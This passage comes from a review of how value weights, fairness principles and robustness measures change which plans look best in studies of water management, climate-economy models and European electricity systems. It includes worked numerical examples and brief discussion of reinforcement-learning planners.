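For example, suppose a planner adds a portfolio's cost in an average year to its cost in a drought year. One portfolio costs 10 on average and 40 in a drought, while another costs 25 in both. Each totals 50, so a search that uses only the total treats them as equal and may discard either one. If it discards the second, a city that could not afford 40 in a drought year would not see the portfolio it could afford.

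The researchers link this bias to Arrow's theorem, but their finding comes from comparing the plans that each search produced and doesn't depend on the theorem. Quinn and colleagues summarise an earlier study of water portfolios by Kasprzyk and colleagues, which found that some framings missed entire regions of trade-offs that mattered for the decision.

Analysts have often merged measures because they expected a search with many objectives to perform badly. Kasprzyk, Reed and Hadka tested this with Borg, the evolutionary algorithm that the Red River study later used in a parallel version, and found that adding objectives can make the search more effective and reliable. This removes one reason for merging measures, although people still have to choose from a longer list of solutions.

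### When one city's robustness costs another's

The utilities that serve Raleigh, Durham, Cary and Chapel Hill in North Carolina can transfer water to one another during droughts. Reed and Herman (2016), in *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change*, describe a model in which each utility sets four numbers: the level of risk at which it restricts customers' water use, the level at which it asks for transfers, the share of revenue it saves for droughts, and the share it spends on insurance.

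The utilities chose their own objectives, which were reliable supply, few restrictions, low average financial losses and low losses in the worst 1 percent of cases. To combine the four utilities' results, the analysts used a maximin rule, optimising for whichever utility performed worst so that the others would do at least as well. Under this rule, a plan that raises the weakest utility's reliability from 98.0 to 98.1 percent beats one that leaves it at 98.0 but raises the other three from 98.5 to 99.9. The rule also ignores how many people each utility serves. A planner could defend it as fair to the weakest city, but it is a value judgment that is not part of the four objectives.

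The utilities also set minimum standards: reliability above 99 percent, restrictions in fewer than 20 percent of years, and worst-case costs below 5 percent (presumably of revenue). Reed and Herman tested four sets of tools, starting with restrictions alone and then adding transfers, savings and insurance in turn. The utilities could meet all the standards only with transfers and financial tools. If the analysts had considered only restrictions, the utilities might have argued about which standard to relax instead of adding tools that would let them meet all three.

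*Beyond optimality* (Herman, Zeff and colleagues, 2014) extended the study of robustness trade-offs in regional water planning to several stakeholders. Work on the four North Carolina utilities found that making any one of them as robust as possible could make the others much less robust. For example, a utility that asks for transfers at the first sign of drought may leave less water for a neighbour that waits. A plan described as "robust for the region" can therefore still leave one city worse off.

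But some of this conflict came from how analysts had searched for plans. *Reducing regional drought vulnerabilities and multi-city robustness conflicts using many-objective optimization* (2017) included a wide range of uncertain futures in the search, instead of finding plans for expected conditions and stress-testing them afterwards. The new plans were substantially more robust for the individual utilities and for the region, and the conflicts between utilities shrank. These gains required the utilities to combine water transfers, financial tools and coordinated limits on demand. So before an adviser tells two cities that their interests conflict, it should check whether a wider search finds a plan that suits both.

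When more parties are involved, a single regional figure hides more of the differences between them. *Defining robustness, vulnerabilities, and consequential scenarios for diverse stakeholder interests* assesses the risks to hundreds of water users in Colorado's part of the Upper Colorado River Basin. Water rights there determine how the risk of shortage is divided among users, so the same dry year can affect two neighbours very differently.

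### How far robustness measures disagree

In the river basin example, minimax regret and maximin led to different plans from the same ratings. Studies of real water systems differ on how often this happens.

*How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* found substantial disagreement in North Carolina. Of the measures that Reed and Herman compare, only one, a satisficing measure, led to a plan there that met all three of the utilities' standards. This is not surprising, because the analysts built that measure from the same kind of requirements that they used to judge the result. The comparison is still useful because it shows that the other measures could lead to a plan that the utilities had already said they would find unacceptable.

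McPhail and colleagues tested a wider set of measures on water supply in Adelaide, the operation of an Italian lake and flood protection on a hypothetical river modelled on the Rhine. *Solving the robustness puzzle* (Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues, 2025) reports that their results suggest different measures will often rank plans similarly. It also describes later work in which changing the set of futures altered the plans' robustness scores considerably but left their ranking fairly stable.

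Experiments by Huang and colleagues help explain why some studies find small differences and others large ones. The researchers applied six measures to a proposed dam in northern Australia and to Lake Como in Italy, using each measure in two ways. In the first, they searched for good policies for each future separately, then used the measure to pick the most robust of them. In the second, they optimised the measure directly during the search.

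One of the six measures is how far a policy's bad results fall below its own median result. When the search optimised this measure directly for the Australian dam, it found policies that scored close to ideal but failed to meet demand almost every day. If a policy leaves demand unmet on 5, 10 and 40 percent of days in three futures, its worst result is 30 percentage points worse than its median. A policy that leaves demand unmet every day in every future has a gap of zero, so it scores as perfectly robust.

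The same measure did far less harm when it was used only to choose among policies that already worked well in at least one future. A flawed measure is therefore more dangerous when a search optimises it than when it is used to rank a sensible shortlist, because the search may find strange policies that wrongly score well. In the Australian case, directly optimising a measure that combines the average result with its variance also led to worse water supply. For direct searches, Huang and colleagues recommend the plain average, the midpoint between the best and worst results, or the worst case, depending on how cautious the decision-makers are.

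Differences in method may explain why their support for the worst case seems to conflict with the Red River study. They used only 9 or 15 fixed futures for each case, and in the Australian case they measured failures as a share of days, which cannot exceed 100 percent. The Red River study's damage score had no upper limit, and its worst case grew with the sample size. Huang and colleagues also warn that a few extreme futures can have too much influence on a direct search.

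*Resilient robust policy design for coupled human water systems* (2026) optimised water policies separately for different scenarios of how society might develop, then tested them across all the scenarios. Policies designed for a future in which adaptation is relatively easy were more robust than those designed for one in which it is hard. This is further evidence that planning for harsh conditions is not always safer.

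No robustness measure is right for everyone, so people could choose one after seeing which policies score well on it. Bonham developed a web tool that lets users do this for Lake Mead, the large reservoir on the Colorado River, with policies simulated in 500 futures. Users can compare how the policies perform on several measures and then revise which measures they care about. This makes the choice of measure visible, but it also lets someone pick the measure that supports the policy they already wanted.

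### Newer studies of who gets the water

Recent river studies have extended the Red River approach from attitudes to risk to fairness. In *Operationalizing Equity in Quantitative Water Resources Systems Modeling*, Mohamed, Bierkens and colleagues (2026) wrote three rival framings for the water supply of Brazil's Federal District, where incomes are very unequal and the risk of drought is high. Generally, a utilitarian framing adds up everyone's benefits, a Rawlsian one puts the worst-off group first, and a sufficientarian one aims to bring everyone up to an adequate minimum. These resemble the average, maximin and satisficing rules, applied to people instead of futures. The choice of framing could fundamentally change the trade-offs and make the same strategies look better or worse.

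Znabei, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Distributive Justice in Multi-Objective Optimization*, found a similar pattern in the Eastern Nile. Building a utilitarian principle into the search improved the system's overall performance, an egalitarian one produced a more varied set of solutions, and one that gave priority to the worse-off sharpened the trade-offs. Analysts must also decide how to measure inequality over time. If two districts take turns running short of water, their yearly supplies are unequal but their ten-year averages may be identical. *Exploring distributive justice in water resource allocation* varies both this choice and the inequality measure across its rival framings for the Conowingo Reservoir in the United States.

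Castelletti, Arnold and Giuliani (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness and Addressing Inequities through Operational Flexibility*, report a more hopeful result for the Zambezi, where planned dams in Zambia, Zimbabwe and Mozambique could double hydropower capacity. They searched for strategies with increasing aversion to inequality between the countries. The strategies they found stayed robust to changes in river flow while balancing hydropower, irrigation and the river's environmental needs within each country. Fairness and robustness therefore need not conflict, at least when the countries coordinate all their reservoirs. The stalled negotiations over the Nile show that such coordination can be hard to achieve.

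The Zambezi study measures inequality with the Atkinson index, which itself contains a value weight. Suppose two countries receive 80 and 20 units of benefit. The index gives the share of the total that someone would give up to have the rest divided equally. That share depends on a parameter for how much the person dislikes inequality. It is 10 percent when the parameter is 0.5, 20 percent at 1, and 36 percent at 2. Castelletti and colleagues tried a range of values, which lets negotiators see what they would give up for each level of fairness. If the analysts had fixed one value in advance, they would have decided for the countries how much inequality matters.

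Overall, these studies confirm that framing can change which plans look good, for fairness as well as for risk. The Zambezi and North Carolina results also qualify the older work by suggesting that better coordination can reduce some conflicts. The evidence is thinner than for the Red River, because the Brazilian, Nile and Zambezi results come from conference abstracts that describe the direction of the effects but not their size.

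AI systems for operating reservoirs require the same choices. *MARLIN* (2025) combines learning agents that coordinate the reservoirs with guidance from a language model. Its objectives cover safety, supply, ecology and efficiency, and each reservoir has its own weight for flood risk in populated areas. Setting those weights means deciding how much more protection a city should get than a village downstream of another dam.

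Other researchers have tried to train AI systems without fixing such weights. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management*, Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues (2025) modelled four dams on the Nile, with monthly decisions over 20 years, to represent the conflicting interests of Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt. They tested learning algorithms that produce a set of policies with different trade-offs, similar to a Pareto set. Specialised water-management methods outperformed the best of these algorithms. Negotiators using the learning algorithms available in 2025 would therefore have had a poorer set of trade-offs to choose from than these specialised methods could already provide.

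## Simulation studies of climate and energy policy

Climate policy affects everyone for centuries, whereas a reservoir rule affects the people along one river for a few decades. Yet the models economists use to find the best climate policy usually give each policy a single score. Researchers have separated that score into its components, using much the same methods they used on rivers. The results show how much depends on values, but some apparent conflicts over values depend on estimates of climate damage.

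### How a climate-economy model scores a policy

An *integrated assessment model* combines simple models of the economy and the climate. Economic output causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces later output. Cutting emissions also costs money. For any schedule of cuts, the model calculates how much people can consume each year, and a welfare formula combines those amounts into a single score. The computer searches for the schedule with the highest score.

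Ferrari et al. (2022), in *From optimal to robust climate strategies*, give the formula for RICE50+, a model that divides the world into 57 regions. It works in two steps. For each year t, it first combines the regions:

E(t) = [p₁c₁^(1 − γ) + p₂c₂^(1 − γ) + …]^(1/(1 − γ))

Here cᵢ is consumption per person in region i, and pᵢ is the region's population weight. E(t) is the amount that would be just as good, by this formula, if everyone had it equally. The second step adds up the years (leaving out a constant):

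W = sum over t of [E(t)^(1 − η)/(1 − η)] ÷ (1 + ρ)^t

The first of the three Greek letters, none of which describes the climate, is γ. It sets how much the model penalizes inequality between regions, like the parameter of the Atkinson index in the Zambezi study. Suppose two regions have equal populations and consume $40,000 and $10,000 per person.

| γ | Label in RICE50+ | Value of an extra dollar in the poorer region, relative to the richer |
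|---|---|---|
| 0 | No inequality aversion | 1 |
| 0.5 | Intermediate (default) | 2 |
| 1.45 | High | 7.5 |
| 2 | Very high | 16 |

The last column is a value weight, though it isn't labelled as one. A modeller who accepts the default is choosing to count a dollar twice as much in the poorer region.

The other two parameters, ρ and η, set the weights between generations as in the Ramsey formula, with η in place of θ. With ρ at its default of 1.5 percent, a unit of welfare a century from now counts 23 percent as much as one today, while at 0.1 percent it would count 90 percent as much. If people in 2125 are four times as rich as people today, an extra dollar for them adds a quarter as much welfare if η is 1 and a sixteenth as much if η is 2, before discounting for time.

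### What the welfare optimum does to the 2°C goal

Nordhaus's DICE model, on which RICE50+ builds, treats the whole world as one region. The US Environmental Protection Agency used it as one of three models for estimating the damage from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Garner, Reed and Keller (2016), in *Climate risk management requires explicit representation of societal trade-offs*, kept DICE's usual welfare score but added three objectives, so that a search could treat all four separately.

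They drew 100 values of climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles, and ran every candidate schedule of cuts through all 100. The Borg algorithm, which Kasprzyk, Reed and Hadka had tested on water supply in Texas, then found 2,914 Pareto-optimal schedules. Their results covered these ranges:

| Objective | Worst value in the set | Best value in the set |
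|---|---|---|
| Welfare, as a change in consumption compared with a world without climate damage | −4.74% | −1.71% |
| Share of the 100 samples in which warming never exceeds 2°C | 0% | 100% |
| Cost of cutting emissions, as a share of consumption | 3.42% | 0.03% |
| Climate damage, as a share of consumption | 5.32% | 0.45% |

On a graph of welfare against the 2°C goal, the set runs from 0 to 100 percent reliability. The welfare optimum lies at the bottom end and misses the goal in practically every sample. Garner and colleagues conclude that it would be hard to argue that the 2°C goal has any weight in the usual welfare score. The welfare optimum's schedule most resembles the one that only minimises the cost of cutting emissions, because discounting shrinks later damage.

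The whole set of alternatives in the table spans about 3 percentage points of consumption, so even a schedule that meets the 2°C goal in all 100 samples gives up no more than that compared with the welfare optimum. Garner and colleagues picked two compromises to illustrate what negotiators might choose. One greatly reduces climate damage and meets the 2°C goal more reliably, but it requires more spending on emission cuts and a fairly modest loss of welfare. The compromises show what is available, but nobody negotiated them, so they are not evidence of what governments would accept.

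Some options also become unavailable over time. When the researchers limited increases in the world's emissions cuts to 20 percentage points every five years, the number of Pareto-optimal schedules fell to 2,251, and the schedules that did best on the 2°C goal and on damage were no longer feasible. A government that follows the welfare optimum while others are still debating its weights may therefore rule out schedules that different weights would favor.

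Separating the objectives did not remove every weight, because the analysis still discounts both damage and the cost of emissions cuts at the model's own interest rate. Someone who thinks it wrong to discount harm to later people will find no axis on the graph for undiscounted harm. The 2°C objective is not discounted, but it is pass-or-fail, so warming of 2.1°C counts the same as warming of 5°C. Garner and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not address justice between countries and that they sampled only a small part of the uncertainty.

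### Choosing among pathways that were each optimal once

Ferrari et al. started from 360 schedules of emission cuts that an earlier study had calculated with RICE50+. Each schedule had the highest welfare score under one set of assumptions about economic growth, climate damage, the discount rate and inequality aversion. The schedules differed widely, and a government could not choose one without relying on the assumptions behind it.

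The researchers reran all 360 schedules in 90 futures, one for each combination of five scenarios for economic development, six estimates of how warming harms growth and three values of climate sensitivity. They scored each of the 32,400 results on welfare, temperature in 2100 and inequality between countries, measured as the ratio between incomes near the top and near the bottom of the range. They then summarised each schedule's results across the futures with seven robustness measures, including the worst case, the best case, a measure that combines the average with the spread, and mixtures of the average with the worst tenth of cases.

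Each schedule thus had a rank on every combination of objective and measure. For each objective, the researchers chose the schedule whose worst rank was best. They chose a fourth schedule, the compromise, by applying the same rule to all the objectives together.

All four schedules cut global emissions quickly until 2050. They also kept warming below 2°C in 2100, with a few exceptions under the schedule chosen for inequality. So a planner who cares mostly about welfare and one who cares mostly about temperature could largely agree on what the world as a whole should do over the next few decades.

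This seems to contradict the DICE result, in which the welfare optimum almost always missed 2°C. Different estimates of climate damage probably explain part of the discrepancy. Ferrari et al. note that several updated models of this type have found the Paris Agreement's temperature limits to be optimal on cost-benefit grounds, and published damage estimates vary enormously. If warming harms growth more than DICE assumed in 2013, protecting the climate conflicts less with protecting welfare, and the apparent conflict between values in 2016 may have been partly due to a poor estimate of damage.

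However, the conflict over values moved to the question of which countries should cut most. Under the compromise, developed countries reach net zero by 2050, while sub-Saharan Africa, Central America, the Middle East and parts of South Asia cut emissions by between 60 and 80 percent. Cuts under the welfare schedule are smaller by about 35 percentage points in North Africa, 20 in South-East Asia and 15 in the Indian subcontinent. Cuts under the temperature schedule are larger and bring nearly every region to net zero. Rich countries make about the same cuts under all four schedules, so the choice between objectives mainly affects poor countries. Payments from rich countries to poor ones might ease the conflict, much as water transfers and insurance did for the cities of North Carolina, but the model does not include them.

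The method also has two limitations. First, every candidate had the highest welfare under some set of assumptions, so the list could not have included a schedule like plan B, which comes first under none of them. Second, choosing by rank, like minimax regret, lets options that nobody picks change the choice. Suppose schedule X ranks 10th on welfare and 40th on temperature, and Y ranks 30th on both. Y wins because its worst rank is better than X's. If someone adds 15 schedules that beat Y but not X on welfare and come last on temperature, Y drops to 45th on welfare and X wins.

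### Putting several theories of justice into one model

Researchers at Delft University of Technology built a model called JUSTICE to compare theories of fairness. Biswas, Akoluk and colleagues introduced it in 2023 in *Exploring the impact of modelling assumptions on distributive justice using JUSTICE*. Users can swap the model's economic model, climate model, damage estimates and welfare formula.

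The two theories that matter most in this work are utilitarianism and prioritarianism. Utilitarians add up everyone's well-being, which gives poor people some priority because an extra dollar usually improves a poor person's life more, and prioritarians give them more priority still. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) defines prioritarianism as the view that a benefit matters more, morally, the worse off its recipient is. If well-being is the square root of consumption, a utilitarian values an extra dollar in the poorer of the two regions above twice as highly as one in the richer region. A prioritarian who also takes the square root of well-being values it 2.8 times as highly. The priority a prioritarian gives someone depends only on how badly off that person is, whereas an egalitarian also cares about the gap between people.

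The 2023 version expressed these theories as extra objectives. The utilitarian framing used total welfare and the number of times temperature overshot a limit. The egalitarian framing added the Gini coefficient, an inequality measure that is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one party has everything. The prioritarian framing added the lowest regional income per person. This measure is closer to maximin than to prioritarianism as philosophers define it, since a gain for the second-poorest region leaves it unchanged. Results that different modellers call "prioritarian" can therefore come from different formulas.

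The first results also showed that the effect of a factual assumption can easily be mistaken for the effect of a moral one. With the climate model from RICE, an older regional version of DICE, the egalitarian framing led to 12°C of warming by 2300 and the prioritarian one to only 0.5°C. With a more realistic climate model called FAIR, all three framings reached 4°C or more and the utilitarian one was the hottest. The utilitarian framing was also the hottest with the RICE climate model when welfare losses were treated as a separate objective. None of these numbers can serve as a forecast, since 0.5°C is less than the warming that has already happened, but they show that a claim such as "egalitarian policies lead to more warming" needs to specify the climate model used.

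### Twelve learning agents and 22 policies

In *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Biswas, Osika and colleagues, 2025), the Delft group combined JUSTICE with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a reward. The group divided the world among 12 agents, each controlling one large region. Every year from 2015 to 2300, each agent chose what share of its region's emissions to cut and what share of the region's income to save, in steps of 10 percentage points.

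The agents pursued two objectives, a cooler planet and higher world output. The algorithm sampled 100 pairs of weights uniformly, trained a set of agents for each pair, and kept the policies that no other policy dominated. Across ten runs with different random seeds, 22 policies remained.

The researchers compared three of them with the single policy that RICE50+ recommends. The climate policy starts with the lowest output but catches up with RICE50+ after 2150, because early emissions cuts prevent later damage. The compromise policy has slightly lower output than RICE50+ in the near term but gains hundreds of trillions of dollars in the long run. It also has the most equal emissions of the four policies on average, whereas under RICE50+ the Gini coefficient for emissions rises to about 0.5 by 2100.

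Biswas and colleagues report that the compromise slightly dominates the RICE50+ policy. In the long run, however, the compromise is hotter, reaching about 3.5°C by 2300, which they attribute to the simpler climate model in RICE50+. The two policies were therefore evaluated in different simulated climates, which weakens the comparison.

The temperature objective also contains a value judgment. Each year's reward is 1 divided by the warming in degrees, so reducing warming from 1.5°C to 1°C raises the reward by 0.33, while reducing it from 4°C to 3.5°C raises it by only 0.04. Half a degree therefore counts about nine times as much when warming is low as when it is dangerously high, which is the opposite of what most people worried about climate disasters would want. The output objective adds up dollars across regions, so it gives no priority to poor ones. This version of JUSTICE had no explicit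 fairness objective, and the researchers calculated inequality only afterwards, using a measure that counts each of the 12 regions equally regardless of population.

Biswas and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The search scores policies by a weighted sum, so it looks only for policies that are best under some pair of weights. All 12 agents receive the same reward, based on world temperature and world output, so they behave more like branches of one world government than like negotiators, although real countries put their own interests first. Twelve regions are also too few to show what happens to small countries. The model starts cutting emissions in 2015, at a speed the researchers call infeasible. They have not yet studied how negotiators would use the results. Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to an AI adviser that offers a range of options instead of one answer,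 but it has not shown that the range helps people agree.

### How much of the disagreement is about values?

Later work with JUSTICE tried to measure this. In *Normative Uncertainty Dominates Near-Term Mitigation Policy Decisions in Integrated Assessment Models*, Biswas, Zatarain Salazar and Kwakkel (2026) searched for separate Pareto sets of policies under utilitarian and prioritarian welfare formulas. The prioritarian policies cut emissions more deeply in every economic development scenario and shifted more of the cuts to developed regions, while the utilitarian policies spread them more evenly.

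They then compared three sources of uncertainty about how much the world should cut emissions. Differences in values explained more than half of the variance in cuts by 2050, followed by differences in economic development and then uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions. Economic development mattered more towards the end of the century.

The conference abstract that reports these figures doesn't name the method or the ranges of values sampled, and the ranges matter a great deal. Methods for dividing up variance generally measure how much the result would vary if one input varied and the others stayed fixed. Suppose the recommended cut for 2050, in percent, is 40 + 40v + 20s, where v is the weight on temperature and s describes the economy. Both can run from 0 to 1, and all values in the sampled range are equally likely. The variance of each term, 40v or 20s, is then the square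 of that term's range divided by 12.

| Weights sampled | Variance from values | Variance from the economy | Share due to values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 133 | 33 | 80% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 33 | 33 | 50% |
| 0.375 to 0.625 | 8 | 33 | 20% |

Only the sampled weights differ between the rows. As in the river basin, the range of weights affects whether a dispute seems to be about values, so the share of "over half" partly depends on whose values the researchers included. A sample of the weights that governments or citizens actually hold would describe a real dispute.

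The change in the share over time is better evidence than the share itself. If the researchers used the same ranges for 2050 and 2100, the choice of ranges cannot easily explain why values matter more for 2050.

Biswas and colleagues also found that the theory of justice mainly determines which regions cut emissions. The total amount cut depends mainly on which policy someone picks from the Pareto set, and so on how they trade welfare against temperature. Most of the variance in total cuts may therefore come from that trade-off, and less from the dispute between utilitarians and prioritarians.

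Zatarain Salazar and colleagues suggest that such an analysis, like the map of weights and inflow, can help a deadlocked group tell whether it disagrees about facts or values. They limit the claim that values can outweigh economic uncertainty to highly aggregated models, which have few regions and little detail. In a model with more sectors and technologies, values might account for a different share of the variance.

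The group has also looked for policies that several ethical views could support. In *Normatively Robust Mitigation Policy to Equitably Distribute the Remaining Carbon Budget*, Biswas, Zatarain Salazar and Kwakkel (2025) fixed the total amount of carbon dioxide that the world can still emit while staying below 2°C, then compared utilitarian and prioritarian ways of dividing it among countries and generations. They report that "normatively robust" policies can bridge the gap between policymakers with different perspectives, but they give no figures for how well such a policy scores under each view. They represented the perspectives as formulas, and no policymakers took part. Because they fixed the total in advance, they also left out disagreement over how much to reduce emissions. That may be sensible where governments have already agreed on 2°C, but it means the policy has to be robust to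 fewer differences in values.

### 696 electricity systems for Europe

Energy planners face a more concrete version of the same problem because they must choose where to build wind farms. Some studies ask stakeholders how they weigh the objectives. Vågerö, Inderberg and Zeyringer (2024) instead took principles of justice from the research literature and used them to judge possible electricity systems for Europe in 2050, all with almost no carbon emissions.

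The researchers' model covers 28 European countries and normally finds the cheapest energy system. They let the total cost rise by 5, 10 or 15 percent and used the model to find the most and the least of one technology that could be built within that limit. They did this for onshore wind, offshore wind, solar and nuclear power, in each country separately and in Europe as a whole. With four technologies, 29 areas, three cost limits, and a maximum and minimum for each combination, this produced 696 designs.

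They then scored each design with a Gini coefficient under six principles, which differ in what countries should share and in proportion to what.

| Principle | A design is perfectly fair if | Lowest Gini | Median Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficiency | each country generates the same share of its own demand | 0.066 | 0.083 |
| Equality | generating capacity is proportional to population | 0.165 | 0.218 |
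| Capability | capacity is proportional to national income | 0.168 | 0.217 |
| Grandfathering | each country keeps its present share of capacity | 0.169 | 0.242 |
| Historic responsibility | capacity is proportional to past carbon dioxide emissions | 0.294 | 0.377 |
| Land burden | each country gives up the same share of its available land | 0.375 | 0.502 |

For example, suppose two countries each have 10 million people and 10 gigawatts of capacity, but one has four times the other's national income. The system is perfectly fair by the equality principle, with a Gini of 0. By the capability principle its Gini is 0.3, because the poorer country has four times as much capacity per dollar of national income.

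Which design was fairest depended on the principle of fairness. Building as much solar power as possible in Germany, at 10 percent extra cost, did best on self-sufficiency. Building as much onshore wind as possible in Germany, at 5 percent extra cost, did best on capability. The rankings of individual countries also changed with the measure. In 2022 Luxembourg, which imports about 80 percent of its electricity, had one of the two lowest values on four of the measures, but it used a large share of its available land. Norway showed the reverse pattern.

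The cheapest system was also less equal than Europe's actual 2022 system under all five principles that allow a comparison. Minimising cost alone implies either that this inequality is unimportant or that governments will compensate the losers. An adviser that recommends "the least-cost plan" is therefore not neutral, because it has adopted that view whether or not anyone intended it. With extra spending, the best design under each principle lowered inequality by 14 to 28 percent compared with the cheapest system.

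These designs are not the fairest possible. The model can handle only linear formulas and the Gini coefficient isn't linear, so the researchers could calculate it only after each design was finished. They also sampled only extreme designs, including some with power plants that never run. They found no design that was fairer than the 2022 system on capability or historic responsibility, but a search for fairer designs might find one.

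Vågerö and colleagues use generating capacity to stand for both burdens, such as spoiled views, and benefits, such as jobs, so it is unclear which of these the countries are sharing. Their "capability" principle, which gives rich countries more capacity, looks fair if turbines are a burden, but if turbines mainly bring work, it gives the most jobs to the countries that need them least. The Gini coefficient is the same in both cases. It also does not measure differences within countries, so a design could put every German wind farm in one region without changing the score.

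The results for equality and capability were similar, so planners might not need to settle the disagreement if those were the only two principles in dispute. The researchers did not look for a single design that would be tolerable under all six principles, although the regret and satisficing measures described earlier would suit that task.

### When worst-case thinking pushes people apart

Robust methods often rely on the worst case, but Botta, Jansson and Richter (2026) suggest in *Pareto climate economics* that doing so can make agreement harder. They consider how much a society should spend on climate policy over the next few decades. They assume that the results are fairly predictable if it spends the minimum or the maximum, and most uncertain in between, because a moderate amount can be spent in many ways and some of them may fail.

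Made-up numbers show how the argument works. Lower figures are better in every column.

| Spending | Lowest possible damage | Highest possible damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 |

Optimists look at the lowest possible damage. If they count a unit of spending and a unit of damage equally, their totals for no, middle and maximum spending are 9, 7 and 10, so they choose the middle. Pessimists look at the highest possible damage and get totals of 10, 13 and 12, so they choose to spend nothing. A pessimist who counts a unit of spending as only 0.7 units of damage gets 10, 11.5 and 9 and chooses the maximum. No weight leads a pessimist to the middle option, for the same reason that no weight selects plan B. As in the basin, two people who nearly agree on values can therefore choose opposite extremes.

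Botta and colleagues conclude that mistrust of governments tends to polarise people between "business as usual" and all-out effort, while trust draws them towards moderate policies. This would be a serious problem for an AI adviser that always reported the worst case as a precaution.

No data support the argument yet, and it needs more assumptions than Botta and colleagues acknowledge. The claim that pessimists find the middle option unattractive depends on how much damage they avoid for each unit of spending, and so on the scale used for damage, although Botta and colleagues say the argument works without directly comparing costs and damages. It also assumes that people trade spending against damage. A pessimist who wants to keep spending below 6 and damage no higher than 8 would choose the middle option, since only it meets both standards. Ferrari et al. also used a cautious rule, based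 on each schedule's lowest rank, and found a compromise. Pessimists' rejection of the middle option therefore comes from combining worst cases with a trade-off between totals, and minimum standards may avoid it.

### Can a formula settle what is fair?

Several of these studies turn theories of justice into equations. *How to build a campfire?* cites the European electricity study as an example of this approach and argues that the approach doesn't go far enough. More than one view of justice may be defensible in a given place, and a model cannot determine which view suits it. The paper proposes that people treat model results as material for moral argument. They would ask what an option's predicted effects, if they occurred, would mean for a particular question of justice, and would have to give reasons for their answers.

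The criticism is valid but limited. A government cannot use six Gini coefficients to decide which of six principles to adopt, and combining them into a seventh number would itself require weights. Vågerö and colleagues agree that distribution is only part of justice and that who takes part in the decision also matters. A formula can also make a disputed principle look more settled than it is, as when "prioritarian" means the lowest regional income in one version of a model and a general welfare formula in another.

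Simulations can show which disagreements over value weights affect the decision. In the study by Ferrari et al., people who weigh welfare, temperature and inequality differently could accept similar global emissions cuts until 2050. They would still have to argue about how much sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia should cut, but they would know what each answer implied for those regions.

The Utrecht researchers also warn against the opposite shortcut, in which planners add up the preferences of whoever attended the meeting and call the result just. Participants may be misinformed or self-interested, and people in distant countries and future generations cannot attend. A climate model can include these people, for example by counting consumption in Africa in 2100, but someone still chooses how much weight that consumption gets.

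## Studies of stakeholders and experiments with decision-makers

Most of the simulation studies used formulas to represent people's values. Real people may struggle to put a number on what they care about, and a list of several hundred plans may not help them. A few researchers have interviewed stakeholders about their weights or tested how people choose with different displays. The interviews deal directly with disagreement over values, while the experiments mostly concern uncertainty about facts.

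### Eleven sets of weights for one campus

*Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (Bergup, Finke and colleagues, 2026) examines how Ruhr University Bochum in Germany could run its campus without greenhouse gas emissions by 2045. The campus uses about as much energy as 12,000 German households. The researchers first asked 16 people what the energy supply should achieve. The 16 included university managers, building operators, students, staff, energy suppliers and a member of a climate group. The researchers used their answers to draw up 11 objectives in five groups: economic performance, environmental sustainability, security of supply, ease of implementation and quality of life on campus.

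The researchers then used a computer model to generate 691 designs, allowing costs up to 30 percent above the minimum. They produced some designs by pushing one technology at a time to its highest or lowest level, and others by pushing groups of technologies that they chose for their effect on the stakeholders' objectives. Pushing groups gave a wider range of results on four objectives, including investment cost and the use of campus land.

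Twelve of the 16 people gave a second interview, and two of them answered jointly, so there are 11 sets of preferences. The energy suppliers did not take part in this round, so they helped choose the objectives but not the weights.

The researchers asked stakeholders for weights using the *swing method*. A stakeholder imagines a design with the worst value on every objective and picks the objective they would most like to move to its best value. That move gets 100 points, and the stakeholder scores the other moves in proportion. Dividing each score by the total gives the weights. In the river basin, both ratings run from 20 to 90, so a resident who gives 100 points to improving the supply rating across that range and 80 to doing the same for the river rating has a w of 100/180, or 0.56.

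Most of the Bochum stakeholders gave economic performance the most weight and quality of life on campus the least. They differed most over economic performance, environmental sustainability and security of supply.

Their comments show that a low weight can mean several things. One person gave no weight to a diverse energy mix because more technologies would need more staff. Another gave it little weight because a mix of technologies is not enough without a mix of suppliers. This second person may care a lot about secure supply but think the objective measures it badly. A third declined to weigh the environmental objectives, saying that long experience in the field made general statements difficult. The analysis later describes this person as giving the environment a relatively low weight, although someone who declines to answer may still care about it.

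### Stakeholders who rejected the weighted sum

Bergup and colleagues also asked how far a good result on one objective could make up for a bad result on another. The stakeholders largely rejected what a weighted sum implies, and accepted only a little compensation. The researchers therefore replaced the sum with a *power mean*, which for two objectives is

V = [w·z₁^γ + (1 − w)·z₂^γ]^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, this is the ordinary weighted sum. A lower γ makes a poor rating count for more, and the researchers set it at 0.2. In the basin, that is enough to make plan B win. At w = 0.5, A and C each score 44.9 and B scores 50, and B stays ahead for any w between about 0.43 and 0.57. The formula that always excludes B is thus one that most of these stakeholders did not accept. (The researchers used the same γ for everyone and estimated it from a few simplified questions, so the exact value is partly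 their own judgment. They tested other values as well.)

They also asked each stakeholder to find the midpoint of some of the scales, the level at which half of the possible benefit has been reached. If costs could fall from 20 million euros a year to 10 million, a stakeholder who puts the midpoint at 17 million values the first 3 million of savings as much as the remaining 7 million. In most answers, as in this example, improvements mattered more when performance was poor. To save time, the researchers asked only about the most important objective in each group and assumed that value rose evenly with performance for the rest.

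### Which designs suited whom

The rankings of the 691 designs differed widely, and the differences followed the weights.

| Stakeholders | Priorities | Typical features of their best-ranked designs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | Protection from energy price swings; low weight on the environment | More heat from pellet boilers; few or no high-temperature heat pumps |
| 7 | Low investment costs | More biomethane boilers; less combined heat and power from biowaste |
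| 6 and 8 | The environment, ahead of running costs and security of supply | Substantial use of high-temperature heat pumps |

These groupings did not match the institutions people came from. An analyst who interviewed one manager and one student, and treated each as representative of a group, could have divided the groups incorrectly.

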